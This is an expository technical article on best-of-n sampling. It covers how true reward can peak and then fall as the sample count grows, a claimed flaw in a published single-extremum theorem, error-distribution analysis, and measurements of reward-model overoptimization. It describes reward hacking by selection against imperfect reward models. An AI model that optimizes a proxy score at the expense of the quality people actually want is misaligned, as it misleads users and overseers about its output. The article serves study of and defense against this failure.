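# Choosing the sample count in best-of-n when true reward eventually falls

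## Best-of-n selection and the two rewards

Best-of-n sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. It draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is a second model trained to predict how good an answer is. Because its predictions are imperfect, answer quality can rise with n, reach a peak, and then fall. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem, from tuning n on labelled samples to replacing the selection rule.

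### The procedure and its uses

In best-of-n selection, a language model called the reference model independently generates n answers to one prompt. A reward model scores each answer, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one and discards the rest. Neither model's weights change. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an early account of the mathematics, also lists "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as names for the procedure.

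Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, count best-of-n among the most widely used methods for improving a finished model's answers, and note that developers also use such sampling to train frontier models. Llama 2's developers, for example, fine-tuned it on answers selected by best-of-n, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic used a variant on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick among the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5%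 to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

The candidates can also be long pieces of work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 independent agents on tasks such as writing GPU kernels and formal proofs, and kept the best result. The gains levelled off quickly. On 10 of 12 tasks, parallel teams of ten agents got better results with the same budget.

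Drawing more answers raises the chance that the pool contains a good one, but it does not ensure that a good one is selected, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes of repeated sampling in general. Whether a good answer is selected depends on the score.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward, or gold reward, is the quality we want. Huang and colleagues' examples are agreement with human preference, acceptance by a proof checker, and success on a suite of unit tests. The proxy reward is the score that the reward model assigns, and the selection rule uses only this score. If a proof checker can score every candidate and acceptance is the only goal, the two rewards are the same and increasing n cannot lower the true reward.

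Usually no such checker exists. People have to read an answer carefully to judge whether it is helpful or factually accurate. Doing this for every candidate is too costly, so OpenAI trains a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reward model's errors to the scarcity of good human labels and the difficulty of reducing aims such as safety to a single number, particularly when safety specifications conflict. Human preferences can also miss what matters, but most of the mathematics below takes some true reward as given.

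### The winner's curse

Even a reward model with no systematic bias tends to overrate the answer it selects. Suppose several answers are equally good and each score equals the true quality plus a random error. The answer with the most favorable error then gets the top score. Economists call this effect the "winner's curse" because the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins the auction and tends to overpay. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-n. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, when analysts rank options by estimated value.

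The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, further growth is slow. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log n), which is only 3.7 at n = 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound in its analysis of best-of-n. Real differences in quality reduce the overestimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) puts the excess for three options at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and at 0.21 when they lie two apart, because the best option then usually has the highest score.

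The highest-scoring sample can still be better than a random pick even when its score is an overestimate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured of several candidate changes, splits the winner's lead over the average candidate into a real part and a lucky part. If quality and error are both normally distributed and half of the variance in scores reflects quality, then half of the lead is real. The best of ten candidates leads by about 1.54 standard deviations, of which 0.77 is true improvement. Both parts keep growing with n, so more samples still improve the winner's true quality, even though it falls short of its score. True reward falls only if the reward model goes wrong in a particular way among the very highest scores.

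A large n exposes such errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that best-of-n can return only what the reference model produces, so its ability to find a rare flaw depends on how often the flaw occurs and on the number of draws. If the reward model scores one kind of bad answer above everything else, and the reference model writes it once in a thousand times, the probability that the draws include such an answer is 1% for ten draws and 63% for a thousand.

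### Score quantiles and the value of the selected answer

Raw scores are awkward to reason about, since every reward model has its own scale. It is easier to work with ranks. The score quantile u of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score below it, so an answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of what the model would write. If no two answers tie, the quantile of a randomly drawn answer is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The quantile of the selected answer is the largest of n such draws, and its density follows in two lines:

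P(largest quantile ≤ u) = P(all n quantiles ≤ u) = uⁿ

density at u = d(uⁿ)/du = n·u^(n−1)

The density of the selected answer's score quantile is flat at n = 1 and concentrates near 1 as n grows. The selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% at n = 10, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. At n = 64, it comes from the bottom 90% only about once in 850 selections, so the reward model's accuracy in that range has almost no influence on the result.

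What matters is how good the answers are at each rank. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers whose score quantile is u. A reward model that carries no information has a flat curve, and a good one has a curve that climbs all the way to u = 1. Since the selection rule sees only scores, it cannot tell apart two answers at the same quantile, and an answer selected at quantile u is worth Q(u) on average. Weighting each Q(u) by the density with which best-of-n selects that quantile gives V(n), the expected true reward of the returned answer:

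V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

The formula also holds for a curve averaged over many prompts. V(n) depends on the scores only through how they rank the answers, so applying any increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged. A single curve determines V(n) for every n, because changing n only shifts the weight along that curve. Gui and colleagues credit Khalaf and colleagues with the earlier use of this framework. The peak n is the sample count at which V(n) is largest, which Khalaf and colleagues call the "hacking threshold".

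### The five-percent example

A made-up reward model shows how far the two rewards can part. Let Q(u) = u for every u below 0.95, and let Q(u) = 0 for the top 5% of scores. This reward model orders 95% of the answers perfectly, and the answers it scores highest are worthless. The integral then stops at 0.95:

V(n) = ∫₀^0.95 u·n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1)

The first factor, n/(n+1), is the average quantile of the selected answer, and also the value V(n) would have if the curve rose all the way to 1. The second factor accounts for the loss from the top 5%.

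| n | Average quantile of the selected answer | Share of selections from the top 5% | V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

True reward peaks at n = 4, and from n = 14 onwards best-of-n does worse than a single random answer. The average proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so proxy scores alone don't reveal the decline.

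Ordinary tests of the reward model would give little warning either. Developers commonly grade a reward model by how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. If every answer at quantile u is worth exactly Q(u), the reward model in the example gets about 90% of random pairs right, since it fails only when at least one of the two answers comes from the top 5%. Gui and colleagues make the general point that such measures average over answers that best-of-n rarely selects when n is large.

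### Distance from the reference model

Instead of n, researchers often use the KL divergence to express how strongly a method has optimized the proxy reward. It measures how far the distribution of selected answers, π, has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. For each answer y one takes log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the logarithm of how much more likely the selection has made it, and averages this over answers drawn from π. For best-of-n the standard expression is

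KL = log n − (n−1)/n

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. The value is 0 at n = 1, 0.64 at n = 4 and 3.17 at n = 64. Growth this slow makes best-of-n a mild form of optimization: OpenAI estimated that a divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample to exact equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the expression grows without limit. The expression is nearly exact when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the n draws.

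For a given KL divergence, one distribution collects more proxy reward than any other. This is the tilted distribution, which reweights each answer by an exponential of its score:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r(y))

Here r(y) is the proxy reward and λ is the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the top-scoring answers. The same distribution maximizes the usual alignment training objective, expected proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. Sampling from it directly is infeasible for a language model because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation.

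Best-of-n does almost as well as the optimal tilted distribution. If the proxy reward is the score quantile, best-of-4 reaches an average of 0.80 at a divergence of 0.64, and the tilted distribution reaches the same average at 0.62. The tilted distribution is optimal only for the proxy reward, however. With a calibration curve like that of the five-percent example, a large λ lowers true reward just as a large n does.

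### Judging a selection rule

Theorists judge a selection rule against a comparator policy, which is a distribution of good answers. The rule's regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus the rule's own. Coverage is how much probability the reference model gives to the comparator's answers, and it matters because no rule can select answers that the reference model almost never generates. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, which is the ratio of the comparator's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the comparator's answers, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

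In the five-percent example, a comparator could pick at random among the answers between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the scores. Its expected true reward is 0.925, so best-of-n has a regret of 0.31 even at the best n. The comparator is 20 times as likely as the reference model to give each answer in that band, so the coverage coefficient is 20.

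## When true reward peaks and then falls as n grows

V(n) is a weighted average of the calibration curve Q(u), and it can fall only if Q falls somewhere. But a dip in Q does not always make V fall. Whether it does, and at what n, depends on the value of one more sample.

### The value of one more sample

Suppose best-of-n has drawn n answers and draws one more. The new answer changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. If the current best is at quantile a and the new answer is at a higher quantile b, the expected true reward changes by Q(b) − Q(a), the sum of the rises and falls in Q between a and b.

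A rise or fall at quantile u therefore counts when the current best lies below u and the new answer lies above it. All n earlier answers lie below u with probability uⁿ, and the new one lies above it with probability 1 − u. Gui and colleagues multiply the two and add up over the whole curve:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1−u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q at u, which is the slope times du where the curve is smooth and the full height of the jump where it jumps. The weight uⁿ(1−u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), which is 0.80 for n = 4 and 0.985 for n = 64. The weight is small far below that point because the current best almost certainly exceeds u already, and small far above it because the new answer rarely exceeds u.

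The gains soon become small. For a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, so that Q(u) = u, the formula gives a gain of 1/((n+1)(n+2)). The second sample adds 0.17 to the expected true reward and the hundredth adds 0.0001. Even a minor defect near the top of the curve can outweigh gains of that size.

In the five-percent example, Q climbs steadily to 0.95 and then drops to 0 in a single jump. The formula separates what each new sample gains on the climb from what it loses at the drop:

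| Sample added | Gain from the climb | Loss at the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.165 | 0.045 |
| 3rd | 0.082 | 0.043 |
| 4th | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| 5th | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 20th | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The gain shrinks much faster than the loss. The fifth sample is the first whose loss exceeds its gain, so V peaks at n = 4.

As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q just below u = 1. V eventually rises if Q is rising there and falls if Q is falling there.

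### The single-extremum theorem

Khalaf and colleagues published a theorem that would make the shape of V simple. It states that for any bounded true reward, V is either monotonic or has exactly one interior extremum, a peak or a trough. The theorem covers any selection rule with a single strength parameter, if raising that parameter shifts probability towards higher score quantiles in a sufficiently regular way. Best-of-n meets this condition because the density of the selected quantile u for a larger sample count n₂, divided by the density for a smaller count n₁, is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u.

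They then distinguish four regimes according to the slope of Q at its two ends:

| Regime | Slope of Q at u = 0 | Slope of Q at u = 1 | Predicted course of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative | rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | negative | positive | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | falls throughout |

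("Grokking" is machine-learning slang for a model that improves suddenly after a long period without progress.)

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", although even as stated it allows V to rise forever. The theorem is appealing in practice because anyone who has found one peak could stop looking for others. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on this when it solves for the n where the slope of V is zero.

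### A curve that turns twice

A short calculation refutes the theorem. Take the calibration curve

Q(u) = u − 1.3u⁵ + 0.65u²⁵

The curve starts at 0, rises to 0.50 at u = 0.63, falls to 0.12 near u = 0.945, and rises again to 0.35 at u = 1. It is smooth, bounded and never negative. Its slope is 1 at the lower end and 10.75 at the upper end, so the four-regime table predicts steady improvement. A reward model could produce such a curve if it overrated a common type of polished but wrong answer and still gave its highest scores to a few good answers.

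To find V(n), integrate each power of u against the density n·u^(n−1). The power uᵏ contributes n/(n+k), so

V(n) = n/(n+1) − 1.3·n/(n+5) + 0.65·n/(n+25)

| n | V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.292 |
| 20 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.272 |
| 1,000 | 0.340 |
| no limit on n | 0.350 |

V rises to a peak at n = 2, falls until n = 20, and then keeps rising, passing its earlier peak at about n = 1,600. It therefore has two interior extrema, but the theorem allows only one. With two samples, the selected answer usually comes from around the hump in Q. With twenty it usually comes from the dip, and with a thousand it comes from beyond the dip. An algorithm that looks for a zero slope would find one near n = 2 and another near n = 20, where V is lowest.

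The mistake is in one step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues treat n as a continuous number and write the slope of V as

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1/n + log u)·n·u^(n−1) du

For a fixed n, the product Q(u)·(1/n + log u) changes sign only once, from negative to positive, at u = e^(−1/n). The proof then uses Samuel Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem. By this theorem, if a function that does not depend on n is integrated against a family of densities such as n·u^(n−1), the integral changes sign no more often as n varies than the function does. The theorem does not apply here because the function itself contains n, and its sign change moves from u = 0.61 at n = 2 to u = 0.95 at n = 20.

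The theorem also seems suspiciously broad. Its proof needs a non-negative true reward, which Khalaf and colleagues obtain by adding a constant to any bounded reward. Adding a constant raises V by the same amount everywhere without changing its shape, so the theorem would cover every bounded calibration curve, even one that changed direction a hundred times.

The four-regime table can also be wrong about the direction of V at small n. Let Q(u) = 1 + u − 2u², which rises slightly until u = 0.25 and then falls to 0 at u = 1. The slope is positive at u = 0 and negative at u = 1, so according to the table V should rise and then fall. In fact V falls from the start, from 0.83 at n = 1 to 0.67 at n = 2 and 0.55 at n = 3. Even at n = 1, V is an average over the whole curve, and the slope at u = 0 is a poor guide to the rest of it. The slope at u = 1 does correctly predict the direction of V for large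 n.

Khalaf and colleagues kept the claim when they presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They state in their slides that the expected true reward "attains at most one extremum", and in the conference abstract they call the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods.

### How many turns V can have

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues proved the weaker statement that V has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q. If they have the same number, they rise and fall in the same order. V can have fewer because best-of-n can smooth out a turn in Q, as it does with 1 + u − 2u². In the counterexample, both curves turn twice. Plotting V against the KL divergence instead of n doesn't change the count, since the divergence increases with n.

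Their proof starts from the marginal-value formula, where the weight uⁿ(1−u) depends on n but dQ(u) does not, so it avoids the error in the earlier proof. The argument resembles Descartes' rule of signs, which says that a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. Suppose dQ changes sign k times, and let c be the quantile of the last change. Treat the increment V(n+1) − V(n) as a smooth function of n, divide it by cⁿ, and differentiate with respect to n. This multiplies dQ(u) by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. The signs below c flip and those above c stay the same, which removes the last sign change. Differentiating reduces the number of zeros by at most one. After k rounds, no sign changes remain and the resulting function has no zeros, so the original increment had at most k.

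If Q never falls, V never falls either, so adding samples is always safe. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one peak, and V peaks at a finite n whenever Q keeps falling all the way to u = 1. That n may be 1, in which case any selection does harm.

With a single-peaked curve, we can also find the best n by increasing it until the next sample brings no improvement. Suppose Q peaks at quantile u\*. Each new sample brings a gain from the rising part of the curve and a loss from the falling part. Dividing both by (u\*)ⁿ leaves the sign of their difference unchanged. The gain then has weight (u/u\*)ⁿ at quantiles below u\*, which shrinks as n grows, while the loss has the same weight at quantiles above u\*, where it increases. So once the loss equals or exceeds the gain, it exceeds the gain for every larger n.

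The rule can fail badly when Q has more than one turn. Suppose the last coefficient of the counterexample is 1.3 instead of 0.65, so that the curve ends at 1 instead of 0.35. V then falls from 0.4018 at n = 3 to 0.4015 at n = 4, so the rule stops at three samples. But V is 0.79 at n = 100 and approaches 1 as n grows.

Gui and colleagues point out that averaging over prompts can create extra turns in the curve. If the curve peaks at a low quantile for easy prompts and at a high quantile for hard ones, the average may have more than one peak even though each group's curve has only one. They recommend examining prompts individually or in groups when the average has several turns.

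The bound on turns also holds for measured curves. Suppose someone has K answers per prompt with known true reward and sorts them by score. The average reward at each rank gives an empirical version of Q. Averaging the true reward of best-of-n over all subsets of n answers gives an empirical V for every n up to K. Gui and colleagues show that each turn in this V corresponds to a turn in the sorted rewards. Noise may add spurious turns to the sorted rewards, but it can't remove one that corresponds to a turn in V.

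### Which errors make the curve fall

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how the reward model errs. In the simplest model of these errors, the score equals the true reward plus a random error that is independent of the true reward, and the true reward is bounded. A very high score can then come from a very good answer or a very large error, and Q's behavior at the top depends on which is more likely.

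Suppose that half of the answers are correct, with true reward 1, and half are wrong, with true reward 0. A correct answer needs an error of s − 1 to get the score s, and a wrong one needs an error of s. The odds that the answer is correct are the density of the error at s − 1 divided by its density at s. Three common error distributions give very different results:

| Score | Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
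|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The entries are the probability that an answer with the given score is correct. Gaussian errors become rare so quickly as they grow that the explanation with the smaller error is much more likely. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with each additional unit of error, so past a certain point a higher score adds no information. The Student-t distribution has a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99, and the score gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

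Gui and colleagues prove the general version:

- With Gaussian error, Q never falls. V rises towards the highest possible true reward, though very slowly. When the true reward varies continuously, the remaining gap typically shrinks like 1/√(log n).
- With Laplace error, Q and V never fall either, but V levels off below the maximum. If b is the scale of the error, the plateau is the average true reward of the reference model's answers after reweighting each by exp(true reward/b).
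- With heavy-tailed error, such as Student-t or Pareto, V returns to the average true reward of a random answer. If any n does better than a random answer, some finite n is best.

Q is non-decreasing for every distribution of true reward exactly when the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. For any other error density, there is a true reward distribution with only two values for which Q falls somewhere.

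With Student-t errors, true reward can peak at a small n. When half of the answers are correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the peak is at n = 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors mainly changes the height of the peak and hardly changes the n at which it occurs. The fall after the peak can be slow, because the advantage over a random answer shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, n^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

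Simulations with up to 512 samples tested these predictions, with the noise adjusted so that the correlation between score and true reward ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. V never fell with Gaussian error, and there was no statistically supported fall with Laplace error. With Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, V fell at every correlation, including 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it eventually falls. A higher correlation makes the fall smaller and later but does not prevent it.

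Gui and colleagues suggest identifying the type of error from the scores of bad answers, by plotting the logarithm of the share that exceeds each score. A line that keeps steepening suggests a Gaussian-like tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail such as Laplace, and a line that flattens suggests a heavy tail. But the shape of the plot depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n because it uses only their order. Replacing each score by its exponential turns a Gaussian tail into a heavy one without changing which answers are selected. The diagnosis is meaningful only on a scale where the error is additive and independent of true reward.

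Under the additive model with independent errors, V ends at or above the value of a random answer in all three cases. In the five-percent example, V ends at 0, below the 0.45 of a random answer. This can happen only if the errors depend on how good the answer is.

Unequal variance in scores is enough to make true reward peak and then fall, even when all errors are Gaussian and good answers score higher on average. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, with good answers' scores having mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and bad answers' scores having mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With two samples, best-of-n returns a good answer 59% of the time. But a score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for good answers and only two and a half for bad ones. The probability that an answer is good peaks at 70% for a score of 1.33, then drops to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score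 of 5. As n grows, the highest score rises, and best-of-n eventually returns a bad answer almost every time.

Gui and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors of unequal variance, V approaches the true reward of the answers with the largest error variance as n grows. V therefore approaches the maximum if those answers are the best, but ends below random selection if they are worse than average. This happens because, at an extreme score s, the error variance affects the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while the true reward affects it only in proportion to s. A reward model that exaggerates can produce such errors, with sizes proportional to the magnitude of the true reward. In that case, if the worst answers lie further below zero than the best lie above it, best-of-n converges on the worst.

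In simulations where the noise was largest for bad answers, V had a confirmed fall by n = 512 at four of the six correlations. In the most severe case it fell by 1.94, on a scale where all true rewards lie between −1.73 and 1.73. One of the reward models that produced a fall had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

When answers are simply correct or incorrect, the result depends on how common each kind is among the highest scores, and no model of the errors is necessary. If the density of incorrect answers has the heavier upper tail, V tends to 0 as n grows, even if correct answers score higher over most of the range.

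### Defects too rare to notice

A defect that affects only the top fraction δ of scores has little influence on V while n is small, because best-of-n rarely selects an answer from that range. Compare two calibration curves that agree everywhere except in the top δ, and call the resulting values V and V\*. Gui and colleagues bound the difference:

|V(n) − V\*(n)| ≤ (r_max − r_min)·(1 − (1−δ)ⁿ) ≤ (r_max − r_min)·nδ

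where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible true reward. The middle expression is the probability of selecting from the top δ, multiplied by the most that such a selection could change. This probability stays small until n approaches 1/δ, so a defect in the top 0.1% becomes prominent only when n is around 1,000.

The peak can come sooner. If we modify the five-percent example so that Q(u) = u except in the top fraction δ, where it is 0, then by the marginal-value formula another sample helps as long as δ(n+1)² is less than 1. This puts the peak n close to 1/√δ. For δ = 0.1% the peak is at n = 31, because by then the gains from reaching a higher u are already tiny. V declines slowly at first, from 0.94 at the peak to 0.89 at n = 100, a loss that a small test could miss. It then falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000, below the 0.50 of a random answer.

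No finite pool of answers can therefore prove that larger values of n are safe. Suppose a developer has 256 answers per prompt, measures V up to n = 256 on a true reward between 0 and 1, and finds that V rises throughout. A defect confined to one answer in 25,600 would change each of those values by at most 0.01, but it would determine the outcome at large enough n. Testing more prompts makes the estimates of V more precise, but sampling further into the tail requires more answers per prompt.

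The classification of errors has the same limitation. If a small share of the scores has heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian ones, the heavy-tailed errors account for nearly all of the extreme scores, and V eventually returns to the value of a random answer. If these errors are half as common, the bound keeps them hidden over twice the range of n. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the pool.

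## How often the fall has been measured

In theory V(n) can rise forever, level off or fall, so only measurement can show how often it falls at practical values of n. Researchers have used a larger reward model as the judge, or chosen tasks where a program can check the result, instead of asking people to judge every candidate.

### A reward model in place of people

The classic curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and its score served as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. When they ran best-of-n against the proxies, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. A simple formula fitted the curves:

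R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold reward over a random answer, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it on a run up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Since the divergence grows only with log n, the fall spans a wide range of n. If the peak is at n = 19, three quarters of the peak gain remains at n = 256, and the gain reaches zero only at about n = 8,100. An experiment that stops at a few hundred samples may therefore show only a shallow decline. The formula cannot hold for every n if the true reward is bounded, because R would fall without limit while V(n) approaches a finite value.

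Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less gold reward under heavy selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance regardless of size. A 6-billion-parameter reference model gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same n.

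These curves measure disagreement between two reward models. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to human judgment, because reward models' scores correlate with one another. The design also leaves out any gap between what human labellers choose and what people want.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold reward on each curve grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost equally well.

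They also prove a limit on the possible gain. Suppose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt. Then no selection method that learns from M comparisons can gain more than

σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once the KL divergence exceeds about log(pM), further selection cannot raise this limit, but it does not necessarily do harm. The fitted law also does not show how far reward falls after its peak, if at all, because it describes only the best point on each curve, which may be at the largest n tested.

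### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

When a program can check answers, no gold model is needed. Gui and colleagues reanalysed PPE, a public dataset for evaluating reward models. It contains 32 answers per prompt from four language models, with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). They covered 13 reward models, for a total of 65 combinations of reward model and task.

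For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were worse in only six combinations, all of them on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy on MBPP+ | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
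| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus-RM-7B had a statistically supported rise and fall, and the 95% interval for the fall is 1.8 to 10.0 points. The Skywork curve has the same shape, but its fall could be due to chance. For the last four models the best n is 1, so selection did harm from n = 2 onwards, although the evidence for InternLM2 1.8B is weak.

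Four of the six models had a rank accuracy (here the share of correct–incorrect pairs put in the right order) below the 50% expected from guessing. These four would have failed an ordinary accuracy test on this task, unlike the reward model in the five-percent example.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a docstring (a description of what the function does) and explanatory text around the code. These are correlations, and Gui and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused the high scores. To check their method, they included a deliberately crude scorer that favors verbose answers, and it had a top-score defect on all five tasks.

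The other 59 combinations had no such defect, but the test only went up to n = 32, where a defect in the top 0.1% of scores could change accuracy by at most about 3 points.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked much further into the tail. They used a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answer-generating model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models that rank highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard scored the answers. The table gives accuracy for four of them, first over all cases and then over the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking:

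| Reward model | Cases | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 2,048 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 1.7B | all | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| | hacking | 15.8% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B | all | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| | hacking | 25.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | all | 33.5% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| | hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
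| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | all | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| | hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for all four, but on some prompts it collapsed. An average curve that never falls can therefore hide prompts on which a large n sharply lowers accuracy.

The hacking rows don't measure how common such prompts are, because Yano and colleagues chose those cases because they showed a fall. Chance also makes the collapse look larger. At n = 8,192, more than half of the simulated draws from a pool of 10,000 answers include the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the end of each problem's curve depends largely on whether that one answer is correct.

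Yano and colleagues found a possible warning sign in most cases. In 71% of them, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the larger variance. If both kinds of score were Gaussian, accuracy would eventually fall to zero in all of these cases, by the unequal-variance argument in the previous section. To estimate when, they equate the approximate highest scores of the two groups:

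μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. The solution is

n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

At n\*, the score of the best wrong answer catches up with that of the best correct one, which is only roughly where true reward peaks. Because the formula for n\* contains an exponential, the result is extremely sensitive to the two variances. The average score statistics for one reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) give n\* = 22. The same statistics for the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH answers from Pythia 12B give a number with dozens of digits. The condition for an eventual fall can therefore be common even though most curves keep rising over any range that anyone could test. The larger estimates mean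 little because real scores are not exactly Gaussian.

### Changing only the input format

The same reward model can produce very different curves from the same answers. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored each answer together with its question, which is the normal format. None of the eight resulting curves had a statistically supported fall by n = 256. Seven peaked earlier, between n = 12 and n = 160, but then lost at most 0.7 points.

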